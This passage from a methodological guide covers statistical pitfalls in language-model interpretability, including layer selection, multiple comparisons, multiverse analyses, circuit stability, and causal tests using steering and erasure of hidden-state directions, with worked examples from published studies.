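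Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result in a neural network. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a randomly weighted copy of BERT, an early Google language model, and averaged the vectors within each sentence. Several of the main axes of variation in these averages correlated with the sentence's sentiment (positive or negative), and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance in cross-validation.

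The analogy with the salmon is imperfect because the random network probably did contain information about sentiment, whereas the salmon's brain contained none about the photographs. An average of random word vectors still depends on which words are in the sentence, and words like "awful" indicate sentiment. Correcting for many tests would remove the salmon result but not necessarily this one. It would still be a mistake to conclude from this result that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

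Méloux and colleagues therefore propose using the p-value formula above with random networks in place of shuffled labels. They trained probes on 1,000 sentences with BERT's real weights and with 20 sets of random weights. Probes on the real network did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did their results differ significantly from those on the random networks. For part-of-speech tags, with 500 sentences, only the middle layers differed significantly from the random networks.

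This is a fairly weak test of whether training helped. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer fails at the 5% level if even one random network matches it. BERT's advantage over the random networks also grew in the later layers, which would be surprising if training had added nothing. More random networks would help, and a correction for testing 12 layers would require them. Dividing the 5% threshold by 12 gives about 0.0042, and a p-value that low requires at least 239 random networks.

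Méloux and colleagues call passing such a test a very low bar. They argue more broadly that many explanations can fit the same data. They call an interpretability task *identifiable* if exactly one of the explanations the researchers allow has the lowest expected error. Suppose a model has two parallel pathways, each able to produce a behaviour alone. An explanation that includes only one pathway can reproduce the behaviour, whichever pathway it is, so collecting more data of the same kind won't settle which one is "the" mechanism. Directions have a similar problem when two of the numbers in a hidden state are always equal.

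Their remedies are to allow fewer explanations, to test cases where the candidate explanations predict different results, and to report uncertainty about the explanation. The team's revised claim does well by this standard because there is a definite answer to whether a given score ranks successes above failures on the same problem, even if no single direction deserves to be called the model's representation of success.

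### Choosing the best layer

Suppose the team picked layer 16 because it had the highest AUROC of all 32 layers. If no layer contained any information and each AUROC had an independent standard error of 0.05, the highest would on average be 2.07 standard errors above chance, or about 0.60. Errors at different layers are usually correlated because the layers process the same attempts. If the correlation between every pair of layers were 0.8, the expected excess over chance would be multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.8}$, and the highest AUROC would average about 0.55, the value below which the team agreed to count a result against its claim.

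The baseline published in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect. The paper announced a competition to predict, from a model's internals, whether a model that solved an olympiad problem would still answer correctly after the problem was changed. The example probe read the last input token at the "best-performing layer" and reached up to 58.4% accuracy in cross-validation, compared with 50% for guessing. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues took this as a sign that the model's internals contain an informative signal.

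Ishraq and colleagues, who entered the competition, found that the probe's accuracy averaged 0.501 across layers and was 0.552 at the layer they chose without using the test data. So more than a third of the apparent advantage over guessing came from choosing the layer after seeing the scores. The rest may also be noise, because an accuracy measured on the competition's 71 labelled cases has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

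The procedure behind the 0.552 is *nested cross-validation*:

1. Set aside one part of the data as a test set.
2. Choose the layer by cross-validation within the remaining data.
3. Fit the probe at that layer on all the remaining data and score it on the test set.
4. Repeat with each part as the test set, and average the scores.

Researchers should choose the penalty on large weights in the same way. They can also make every choice on the training data and then test on a separate dataset, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) did for its choice among 32 layers. A shuffled-label baseline can account for selection too, but only if researchers pick the best layer again after every shuffle.

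The bias from choosing a layer can be small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compared accuracy at the best of 12 layers with accuracy at layers chosen on held-out data, and the average difference per task was 0.001 to 0.019. The bias is smaller when estimates are precise or when one layer is clearly better than the rest.

Even when the score is unbiased, it can be unclear which layer is best. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* repeated nested selection on 50 random splits and chose layer 30 in 16 of them, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. This is good evidence that the later layers contain the signal, but it wouldn't support a theory about what happens at layer 30 specifically.

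The choice of metric can also change the result. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Their choice of regularisation also mattered. Restricting the linear probe's weight matrix to rank 10 lowered its accuracy on the real tags by only 0.2 points but its control accuracy by 7.2.

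### Correcting for many tests

If the team runs 12 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect exists, it has a 46% chance of getting at least one significant result. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, but it is too strict when the tests are strongly correlated, as tests of neighbouring layers usually are.

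The *maxT* method accounts for the correlation between candidates. The researchers shuffle the labels, recompute the statistic for all 12 candidates and record only the largest value. After many shuffles, they compare the best real result with these maxima.

Ishraq and colleagues used this correction when choosing among 12 statistics for predicting robustness, and still chose badly. The best statistic in their tests measured how improbable the model found the least likely tokens in the problem, which is a sign of whether it saw the problem in training. Its AUROC was 0.867 (95% interval 0.728 to 0.973), with a corrected p-value of 0.001. On the competition's hidden cases, it got 4 of 14 right, while a simpler statistic that had failed their tests, the average improbability of all the tokens, got 10 right.

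Chance is unlikely to explain why only 4 of the 14 predictions were correct. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, an AUROC of 0.867 corresponds to about 78% accuracy at the best threshold. At that accuracy, 4 or fewer of 14 independent predictions would be correct about once in 10,000 tries.

A better explanation is that the relationship differed between the two sets. The average-improbability statistic had already reversed in this way elsewhere. When Ishraq and colleagues used it to predict that answers to more familiar problems would be more robust, the AUROC was 0.683 on MATH and 0.358 on labelled competition problems. The maxT correction can show that chance among 12 candidates doesn't explain a result, but not that the result will hold for other problems. Ishraq and colleagues conclude that researchers should validate a method on a different population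 from the one they used to choose it.

Corrections for multiple comparisons also cover only the tests that researchers count. *For Statistical Transparency* (2016) quotes the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who point out that the multiple-comparisons problem arises even when researchers run a single analysis, because they might have made different choices if the data had looked different. For example, if a team chose layer 16 after looking at a plot, counting only the test at layer 16 leaves out the other layers the team might have chosen.

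### Running every defensible analysis

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, suggest making this flexibility visible with a *multiverse analysis*, in which researchers list the reasonable options at each step, run every combination and report all the results. Their example was a finding that women's religiosity depended on the combination of their fertility and relationship status. The single published analysis had a p-value of 0.012 (Tuerlinckx, Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2019, *increasing transparency through a multiverse analysis (and a few other things)*). The original researchers had to choose how to sort raw answers into categories such as "high fertility" and "single", and other reasonable choices would have given different data. Steegen and colleagues concluded that analysing only one of the possible datasets can be misleading.

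The team's choices might include:

- five layers near the middle of the model;
- readings after 150, 200 or 250 tokens;
- a difference of means, or logistic regression with one of three penalties;
- weighting problems equally or by their number of success-failure pairs.

This gives 5 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 120 analyses. Suppose the within-problem AUROC ranges from 0.49 to 0.63, with a median of 0.57, and exceeds 0.55 in 84 analyses (these numbers are invented). Reporting only an analysis with an AUROC of 0.62 would have given readers too favourable an impression. If most of the 36 analyses that did not exceed 0.55 used readings taken after 150 tokens, the signal may appear later in the attempt. If they were scattered across all the choices, it would be harder to say what the claim depends on.

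The 120 results aren't independent, but the team can test them together by shuffling outcomes within each problem, rerunning all 120 analyses and counting how many exceed 0.55. Repeating this shows how often chance alone would produce 84 or more.

A team's choice of which options to list can make a result look stable, if many are near-duplicates of its preferred analysis, or fragile, if the list includes methods that nobody would defend. Short et al. (2026), in *Multicurious*, note that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have a strong theoretical basis, so reasonable people will draw up different lists. The team should write its list before seeing results and leave out options that change the question, such as a reading at the end of the prompt, which can't test the revised claim.

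### What different choices did to circuits

The best evidence on how much such choices matter comes from research on *circuits*, sets of connections between a model's components that supposedly carry out a task. To find a circuit, researchers estimate how much the output would change if they replaced the signal along each connection with the signal from an altered prompt, then keep the connections with the largest effects. They often compare two circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

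Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated this search on three small models and three simple language tasks. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56 with 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the index exceeds 0.8 under resampling.

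Changing the method had a larger effect. In one version of Llama-3.2-1B, some settings produced circuits whose overlap with a typical circuit for the same task was only 0.07 to 0.09. But low overlap didn't necessarily mean worse performance. In a task that involved completing a year with a later one, a circuit with an overlap of 0.086 disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts, compared with 19% for the typical circuit. In another task, all the circuits disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of prompts, and it isn't surprising that circuits this poor differ from one another.

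Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a preregistered multiverse analysis of how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale combined published options for seven choices, including the search method, the metric and the size threshold, into 15,840 analyses, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers performed the task and how many components were involved.

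Two randomly chosen analyses led to different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, made in 41% of analyses, was that the behaviour depends on many components, mostly in early layers. The next most common, made in 28%, was that it depends on a few components, mostly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. Requiring the same metric in every analysis reduced the disagreement rate only to 59.4%.

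Much of this disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claims, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed about the layers. This fairer measure still shows substantial instability.

The comparison with random circuits also depended on size. At equal sizes, the discovered circuits led to more consistent claims than random ones, with 27.1% disagreement about layers against 38.2%. Across all analyses, they led to less consistent claims (73.2% disagreement against 67.7%), but random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every component and so all lead to the same claim. A random baseline can therefore mislead when it isn't matched on a property that affects the result.

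Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. In their main task, the model had to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. For example, if the prompt contains A B C D and ends with A B C, the model should produce D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how common the tokens were, added a mixed condition, and extracted three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

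The circuits differed between bands, and circuits for rarer tokens were larger. But connections found only with one band's tokens also helped with tokens from the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal states between bands and found no reliable signs of different computations. They conclude that the search returns one of many interchangeable circuits.

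The study included a check that its tests could detect a real difference. In six small models trained to follow two separate rules, the same procedure detected differences in both the structure and function of the circuits. On the copying task, the test could detect an advantage of about 1 to 3 percentage points for a circuit on its own band. The conclusion is therefore fairly secure for this task, although the study doesn't rule out differences at individual token positions or within a component.

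Mahale rejects this explanation for the GPT-2 circuits. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, but almost all of that agreement was what chance would produce given their accuracies. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. This shows that the circuits were not interchangeable, but many of them hardly performed the task. The smallest had an accuracy of about 51%, close to guessing between two names. The largest were about 95% accurate, so a low kappa mainly means that they made their few errors on different examples, and they could still share a mechanism.

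The search method may explain part of the conflict. Both studies that found unstable circuits used fast approximations to estimate each connection's effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed connections one at a time and measured the effect directly. In their models with more than 160 million parameters, the circuits found this way kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size found by one of the fast methods kept only 2% to 15%. The studies also used different tasks and models, so a direct test would need to apply both methods to the same task and compare only circuits that perform it well.

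Even if the team's 120 analyses give directions with low cosine similarity to one another, those directions can still give nearly the same scores. Before concluding that they capture different things, the team should correlate their scores on the same held-out attempts, after subtracting each problem's average.

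## From a stable correlation to a claim about causes

The checks so far only read hidden states. They can show that the team's direction predicts success, but the team would also like to show that the model uses it. Showing this normally takes an experiment, although one statistical method infers causes from stability alone.

### When stability is evidence of causation

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) set out the method in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction*. It relies on the idea that the causes of an outcome keep predicting it in the same way when other parts of the system change, whereas other correlates often don't.

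Suppose that $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$:

$$Y = X_1 + \varepsilon, \qquad X_2 = Y + \eta,$$

where both noise terms have a variance of 1. If $X_1$ also has a variance of 1, regressing $Y$ on $X_1$ gives a slope of 1, and regressing it on $X_2$ gives a slope of 2/3. In a second environment, where $X_1$ has a variance of 4, the slopes are 1 and 5/6.

The method takes every set of predictors, including the empty set, and tests whether $Y$ has the same distribution given those predictors in both environments. $X_1$ passes alone and together with $X_2$. $X_2$ alone fails, and so does the empty set, because $Y$ varies more in the second environment. The method returns the variables that appear in every passing set, here only $X_1$. Peters and colleagues proved that with tests at the 5% level, everything the method returns is a direct cause with at least 95% probability.

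This guarantee holds only if the environments don't change the process that turns the causes into the outcome, although they may change the predictors. It also requires that no unmeasured variable influences both the predictors and the outcome, and that the statistical model is correct. If the environments don't differ at all, even the empty set passes and the method returns nothing.

Changing the temperature does almost the opposite of what the method needs. It leaves the predictor, the team's end-of-prompt scores, unchanged but alters how the attempt continues, which is part of the process that leads to success or failure. For the reading after 200 tokens, the team would have to vary the temperature only for those tokens and keep it fixed afterward.

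Difficulty levels don't meet the conditions either, because a problem's difficulty can affect success without acting through the score. In the earlier example, the score only registers whether a problem is easy, and the success rate is 90% on easy problems and 10% on hard ones. Suppose three test sets contain 20%, 50% and 80% easy problems. The overall success rate rises from 26% to 50% to 74%, so the empty set fails. But a high score means a 90% chance of success in all three sets, so the score passes. If difficulty is missing from the list of predictors, the method will return the score as a cause of success, even if changing it would have no effect.

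A stable AUROC is also weaker evidence than the invariance this method tests, because AUROC can stay the same while the chance of success at a given score changes a lot.

### Three levels of claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about language models into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The table shows how they apply to the team's direction.

| Level | Question | Evidence | Claim it can support |
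|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the score and success go together? | Reading hidden states | Success is decodable at layer 16 |
| Intervention | Does changing the score change behaviour? | Steering or erasure, averaged over many attempts | This edit changes behaviour under the tested conditions |
| Counterfactual | Would this attempt have gone differently with another score? | The same attempt with a changed hidden state, plus assumptions about what stays fixed | This attempt failed because of its low score |

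The team's results on decoding and transfer are all correlational, so they don't establish the causal claim that the model uses the direction.

Evidence from a successful intervention also has limits. If adding a direction makes a model refuse requests, Joshi and colleagues would call the direction a control handle for refusal. The direction may still combine several concepts, or work by a route the model doesn't normally take. An edit that is sufficient to change behaviour doesn't show that the edited component is necessary, because other components might do the same job.

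Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. For about half, the wording could suggest a stronger kind of claim than the method supported. They judged the kind of claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely, so the result is better evidence of unclear language than of wrong findings.

Researchers can partly test counterfactual claims about a language model by rerunning an attempt with the same random numbers and one changed hidden state. The rerun shows what that particular change would have done, but not what would have happened if the model had been "more confident" and otherwise the same, because nobody knows which change to the hidden state would make only that difference.

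### Which vector to change

A probe's weights can be a poor guide to where the signal is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) proved this for brain recordings in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. Take two channels,

$$x_1 = y + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $y$ is the signal and $d$ is an unrelated disturbance that reaches both. The second channel contains no signal. But $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $y$ exactly, so the best classifier has weights $(1, -1)$ and relies on both channels equally. A researcher who treated the weights as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that the second channel responds to the signal.

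For a linear model with weights $w$, Haufe and colleagues showed that the vector

$$a = \frac{\Sigma w}{w^\top \Sigma w}$$

describes how each channel varies with the model's output, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the channels. In the example, $a = (1, 0)$. For two classes and a classifier fitted by least squares, $a$ points along the difference of the class means.

Whether erasure removes the signal depends on which vector is projected out. Removing the component along the weights leaves $y/2 + d$ in both channels, so a new classifier can still predict $y$, though less accurately. This edit also adds signal to the second channel, which had none. Removing the component along $a$ leaves 0 in the first channel and $d$ in the second, so no signal remains. More generally, projecting out the difference between two class means leaves no signal that a linear probe can use. Regressing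 out the source dataset had the same effect for Sahoo and colleagues.

The team's direction comes from logistic regression, so it may predict well and still be the wrong vector to edit. The team should also test the difference of means, although that vector shows only where information about success appears, not how later layers use it.

### How to run the experiment

1. Choose the behaviour that should change if the model uses the direction.
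2. Steer by replacing each hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha u$, or erase by replacing it with $h - (u \cdot h)\,u$, where $u$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the dose.
3. Make the same kind of edit with many random directions, matched in size.
4. Use several doses in both directions, and choose any preferred dose on separate problems.
5. Include a positive control, which is an edit that should work if the code and doses are adequate.
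6. Measure side effects, such as repetition, unfinished answers and accuracy on unrelated tasks.
7. Repeat the experiment at each decoding setting and in each problem group, and resample by problem to get intervals.

An internal estimate of a model's chance of success could affect whether the model checks its work or gives up, but raising that estimate might not help it solve the problem. Similarly, moving the needle on a fuel gauge can change when a driver stops for petrol, but it doesn't put petrol in the tank. Measuring only accuracy could therefore miss the estimate's effect, so the team should also measure how often the model checks its work, how long it reasons and its stated confidence.

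"Matched in size" means different things for steering and erasure. For steering, the added vectors should have the same length. For erasure, equal length is not enough, because erasing two unit vectors can remove very different amounts of a hidden state. Erasing a random direction in 4,096 dimensions removes on average only 1/4,096 of the hidden state's squared length, while erasing a fitted direction may remove far more.

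In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trained on both images and text use vision-related directions to solve puzzles stated only in words. In one model, Chameleon-7B, they erased the difference between the average text and image vectors across a block of early layers. Accuracy fell by 15.2 percentage points more on a spatial task than on a logic task. As a control, they erased random directions, removing the same amount from the hidden states, and this difference averaged −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6. The effect therefore depended on the direction as well as on how much the edit removed.

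They also chose their doses on 125 examples per task and tested them on 125 others. Side effects need checking too, because in another model, BAGEL, the dose they used to show a selective effect on spatial tasks also lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 53.6 points.

### Liu's attempts to correct medical errors

Liu ran one of the most thorough published tests of this kind, editing hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B while it answered 1,273 medical exam questions at temperature 0.1. The test focused mainly on what the paper calls *overthinking*, a wrong attempt at a question that the model answers correctly at least 60% of the time. Such errors look correctable because the model can usually find the answer.

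| Edit | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Steering along the direction for each type of failure | −0.2 |
| The same, at three or five layers at once | +0.2 and −1.6 |
| Steering with directions from the end of the prompt | +0.2 to +1.6 |
| Steering along the component shared by all types of failure | −12.1 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Erasing a random direction (average of ten, on 300 questions) | +0.3 |
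| A learned nonlinear edit | +2.8 |

None of the 29 linear steering settings reliably helped. They covered difference-of-means vectors, probe weights, several layers, and subspaces of up to five dimensions. For the method in the first row of the table, the 90% interval runs from −2.4 to +2.0, inside the 2.5-point margin Liu chose in advance, so a gain above that margin is unlikely.

The evidence on the other settings is weaker, since each test had only about 20% power. Liu argues that if the true gain were at least 2.5 points, the probability that all 29 results would be near zero is below $10^{-15}$. That can't be right, because the settings share a model, test questions and overlapping directions. Even if the 29 tests were independent, the probability that they would all miss a real effect is $0.8^{29}$, or about 0.0015.

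In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, the edits changed 38% to 56% of answers, so they weren't too weak to matter. As a positive control, Liu steered the same model towards refusing requests. Refusals rose from 4 to as many as 9 out of 50 borderline prompts, while steering away from refusal had almost no effect. This shows that the code worked, but not that the layers and doses in the medical tests were suitable for correcting errors. The control used layers 26 to 28 and doses of 2 to 6, while the medical tests mostly used middle layers and doses of up to 3.

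The 12.1-point loss is surprising because the shared direction points from incorrect attempts towards correct ones. Liu estimated the direction at the last token of finished answers but added it while the model was still writing, which may be one reason for the loss. Pushing the model towards a state typical of finished correct answers may make it worse at working out an answer.

Liu gives two possible reasons for the loss from erasure, that the model needs this direction or that it needs only others that overlap with it. The geometry gives some support to the second, since about 88% of the overthinking vector's squared length lies along the component shared with other failures. But the model could also need that shared component, so this doesn't settle the question.

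A third possibility is that erasing the overthinking direction removed more of the hidden state than erasing the random ones did. Liu gave the random directions the same rank but didn't match how much erasing them removed. On the same 300 questions, erasing the overthinking direction lowered the score by 3.9 points, while erasing the worst of the ten random directions lowered it by 2.0. With ten random directions, a rank-based p-value can't be below 1/11, or about 0.09. A much better test would match the amount removed and use a hundred random directions.

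The nonlinear edit was a small neural network that Liu trained to move the hidden states of overthinking attempts towards the average for correct ones. It corrected 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong, which raised accuracy from 66.8% to 69.7% ($p = 0.025$). This is some evidence that other kinds of edit can work even though linear steering failed. Liu doesn't report a control network trained on shuffled labels, which would show how much of the gain depends on information about correctness.

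Liu also tested steering under greedy decoding and at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7. Accuracy changed by +2.0, −2.7 and −1.3 points, but each test had only 100 questions, too few to show whether the effect depends on temperature. On science and engineering questions, steering along the directions for each type of failure again had no effect, and steering along the shared direction again did harm.

### Two tests of a difficulty direction

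The team's direction may partly track difficulty, and two studies have steered along difficulty directions, with different results.

Ishraq and colleagues shifted the hidden states of Qwen3.5-4B at layer 15 along the direction from their reasoning-length probe, by two standard deviations up or down at every prompt token, on 60 problems. The edit persisted through the network. The probe's readings at later layers moved as expected, by about 0.19 on a logarithmic scale whether the shift was up or down, while shifts along a random direction moved them by 0.01.

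If reasoning length had followed the probe's readings, the model would have reasoned for about 30% to 45% longer under the upward push than under the downward push. The observed difference was 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 9% shorter to 12% longer. This is a convincing null result for that dose at that layer. Ishraq and colleagues note that the probe reads 20 to 50 dimensions, so a larger edit, or an edit to the whole subspace, might still have an effect. Accuracy also stayed the same, but it was already between 93% and 96%, which left little room for improvement.

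Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along a direction that predicts how hard people find competition problems, using doses from −3 (towards "easier") to +3 (towards "harder"). Steering towards "easier" raised accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems at every level of predicted difficulty, with the largest gains at −3. Steering towards "harder" lowered accuracy on medium and hard problems, except that accuracy on hard problems rose at +1.

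Steering may have helped by preventing repetitive loops, without changing how the model judges difficulty. In one example, the unsteered model repeated a meaningless fragment until it reached the length limit, while at −3 it wrote code and found the right answer. Lugoloobi and Russell report that steering towards "easier" generally shortened responses and produced more code.

Almost any disturbance might interrupt a loop, which could explain the improvement. The opposite push mostly did harm, which is evidence against this explanation, because a generic disturbance should help in both directions. But a random direction could also happen to help when pushed one way and do harm when pushed the other. Lugoloobi and Russell report no results for random directions, so their result doesn't show how unusual the difficulty direction is.

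The two results are compatible. The smaller model often failed by repeating itself, so an edit that stopped this could greatly improve its accuracy and shorten its answers. Qwen3.5-4B already solved nearly all its problems and rarely hit the length limit. The probes also had different targets, and the doses were on different scales. Testing both directions in both models, with doses measured in standard deviations and a set of random directions for comparison, would show which of these differences matters.

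### Readable directions without a matching effect

Other studies from 2026 found that the directions a probe can read are not always the ones whose removal changes behaviour. The BAGEL model has one pathway for understanding images and another for generating them, and Zhang and colleagues computed a separate direction for each. A probe that used only the understanding direction was 73% accurate, well above probes that used random directions, but erasing that direction did not harm spatial tasks more than logic tasks. Erasing the generation direction harmed spatial tasks 16.8 points more than logic tasks, and none of 22 random directions produced as large a gap.

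In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) studied a model with 27 million parameters that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states. On Sudoku, linear probes detected rule violations with about 88% accuracy. Erasing the probes' directions changed performance no more than erasing random directions did. Removing the main state at every step, however, lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points.

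This shows that the model doesn't depend heavily on those vectors. It is weaker evidence that the model ignores information about violations, because Rodrigues and Kang erased the probes' weights, which can leave much of the signal in place, as in the example from brain recordings. A new probe on the edited states would have shown how much remained.

Their results on mazes don't have this problem. Probes could predict from either state whether the model's path was valid, with accuracies of 95.7% and 92.1%. But replacing the second state with one from another maze, at any step from the fourth onwards, made 43% to 56% of valid paths invalid. Replacing the first state had little effect until the final step. Probe accuracy alone would have suggested that the two states played similar roles.

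### How interventions can mislead

Backup pathways can hide a real dependence. If either of two components is enough to produce an answer, erasing one of them changes nothing, and a researcher who tests them separately will conclude that neither matters. In the Emu3 model, Zhang and colleagues found two groups of layers where erasure harmed nearly the same tasks, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two patterns of harm. They suggest that the model holds redundant copies of spatial information. These copies can't fully substitute for each other, because erasing just one still did harm.

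The team faces this problem within a single attempt. If it edits the hidden state only at token 200, later tokens can still draw on the states at the 199 earlier positions. The team should therefore also try editing every position and several layers together, and check whether the score recovers at later layers.

An intervention can also have an effect by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe such a case in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose one direction, $v_1$, has the value +1 or −1 depending on some property, but nothing later in the network reads it. Another direction, $v_2$, strongly affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. Researchers then test the combined direction

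$$v = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

by *patching*, which means replacing the component along $v$ with its value from a different input. If the value along $v_1$ is −1 in the original input and +1 in the other, patching adds 1 to both directions. The value along $v_1$ becomes 0, which has no effect, and the value along $v_2$ becomes 1, which changes the output. The researchers might conclude that the model uses $v$ to represent the property, although patching either direction alone would have done nothing.

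Erasing $v$ creates the same problem. If the value along $v_1$ is +1, erasure moves the value along $v_2$ from 0 to −1/2. Makelov and colleagues found directions like this in GPT-2 small. When they removed the part of a direction that couldn't affect later layers, the direction lost much of its effect, which wouldn't happen if that part had been irrelevant.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about what counts as a good explanation, but the arithmetic is sound. The team can guard against this problem by checking that its edited states stay within the range seen in normal use.

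Edits can also be incomplete or unselective. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both problems in BERT, on a task where the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys". They edited BERT's information about the subject's number and checked the results with separately trained probes. *Completeness* measures how fully an edit changes the intended property, and *selectivity* measures how little it changes another property, here the number of the nearby noun.

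At the last layer, two methods that try to remove the subject's grammatical number had completeness of only 0.33 and 0.30, with selectivity near 0.78 for both. A linear method that swaps singular and plural scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. Nonlinear replacement methods had selectivity below 0.40 at this layer, although they were the most reliable at earlier ones.

The low scores for removal may partly come from the measure. For a property with $k$ possible values, completeness is

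$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(P, U),$$

where $P$ is the probe's output, $U$ gives every value equal probability, and $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between them. Suppose an edit removes all information about number, but the probe then gives "singular" a probability of 0.9 for every sentence. Then $\delta$ is 0.4 and completeness is only 0.2, even though the erasure was perfect. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that their probes never saw erased states in training, which could explain the low scores. To check its own edits, the team should also train a new probe on the edited states and see whether it does better than chance.

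An average effect can hide opposite effects on different problems. The informal post *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis* gives an example in which a model's answers to questions about gun rights were steered. The average rose smoothly with steering strength, but a significant fraction of individual examples moved the other way. If steering raised success by 20 points on 60% of the team's problems and lowered it by 20 points on the rest, the average gain would be 4 points.

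The post recommends reporting the variance along with the mean. When attempts are sampled, some of that variance is noise. Suppose steering raises the success rate of every problem from 50% to 60%, and the team makes ten attempts at each problem with steering and ten without. About a quarter of the problems would still have fewer successes with steering. Before claiming that steering lowers the success rate on some problems, the team should repeat the comparison on those problems with new attempts.

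### Reading a null result

A null result may also mean that the researchers edited the wrong vector. Zhang and colleagues first estimated a vision-related direction in Chameleon-30B without real images, and erasing it had no selective effect at any of 19 combinations of layers and dose. When they estimated the direction again with real images, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.4 to 0.6 with the old one, and erasing it in the middle layers harmed a spatial task by 33.2 points more than a logic task.

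The result also depends on the type of edit. In Chameleon-7B, erasing the direction at one layer lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points, but adding a fixed amount of the same direction gave no reliable benefit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the information lies in how the component varies from token to token, which adding a fixed amount can't supply. A model can therefore depend on a direction even if steering along it doesn't help, so Liu's 29 steering results don't rule out that the model uses the directions.

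A null result is most informative when the edit demonstrably changed what it was meant to change, a positive control worked at the same layer and dose, and the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter. Ishraq and colleagues' test meets the first condition and, for reasoning length, the third.

Suppose the team erases its difference-of-means direction at layer 16, at every position, and a new probe then does no better than chance at that layer. The success rate rises by 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.5. The team can conclude that removing what a linear probe can read at this layer lowers the success rate on these problems by less than one percentage point, if at all. The model might still encode its chance of success nonlinearly, recompute it at a later layer, or use it for something other than getting the answer right.
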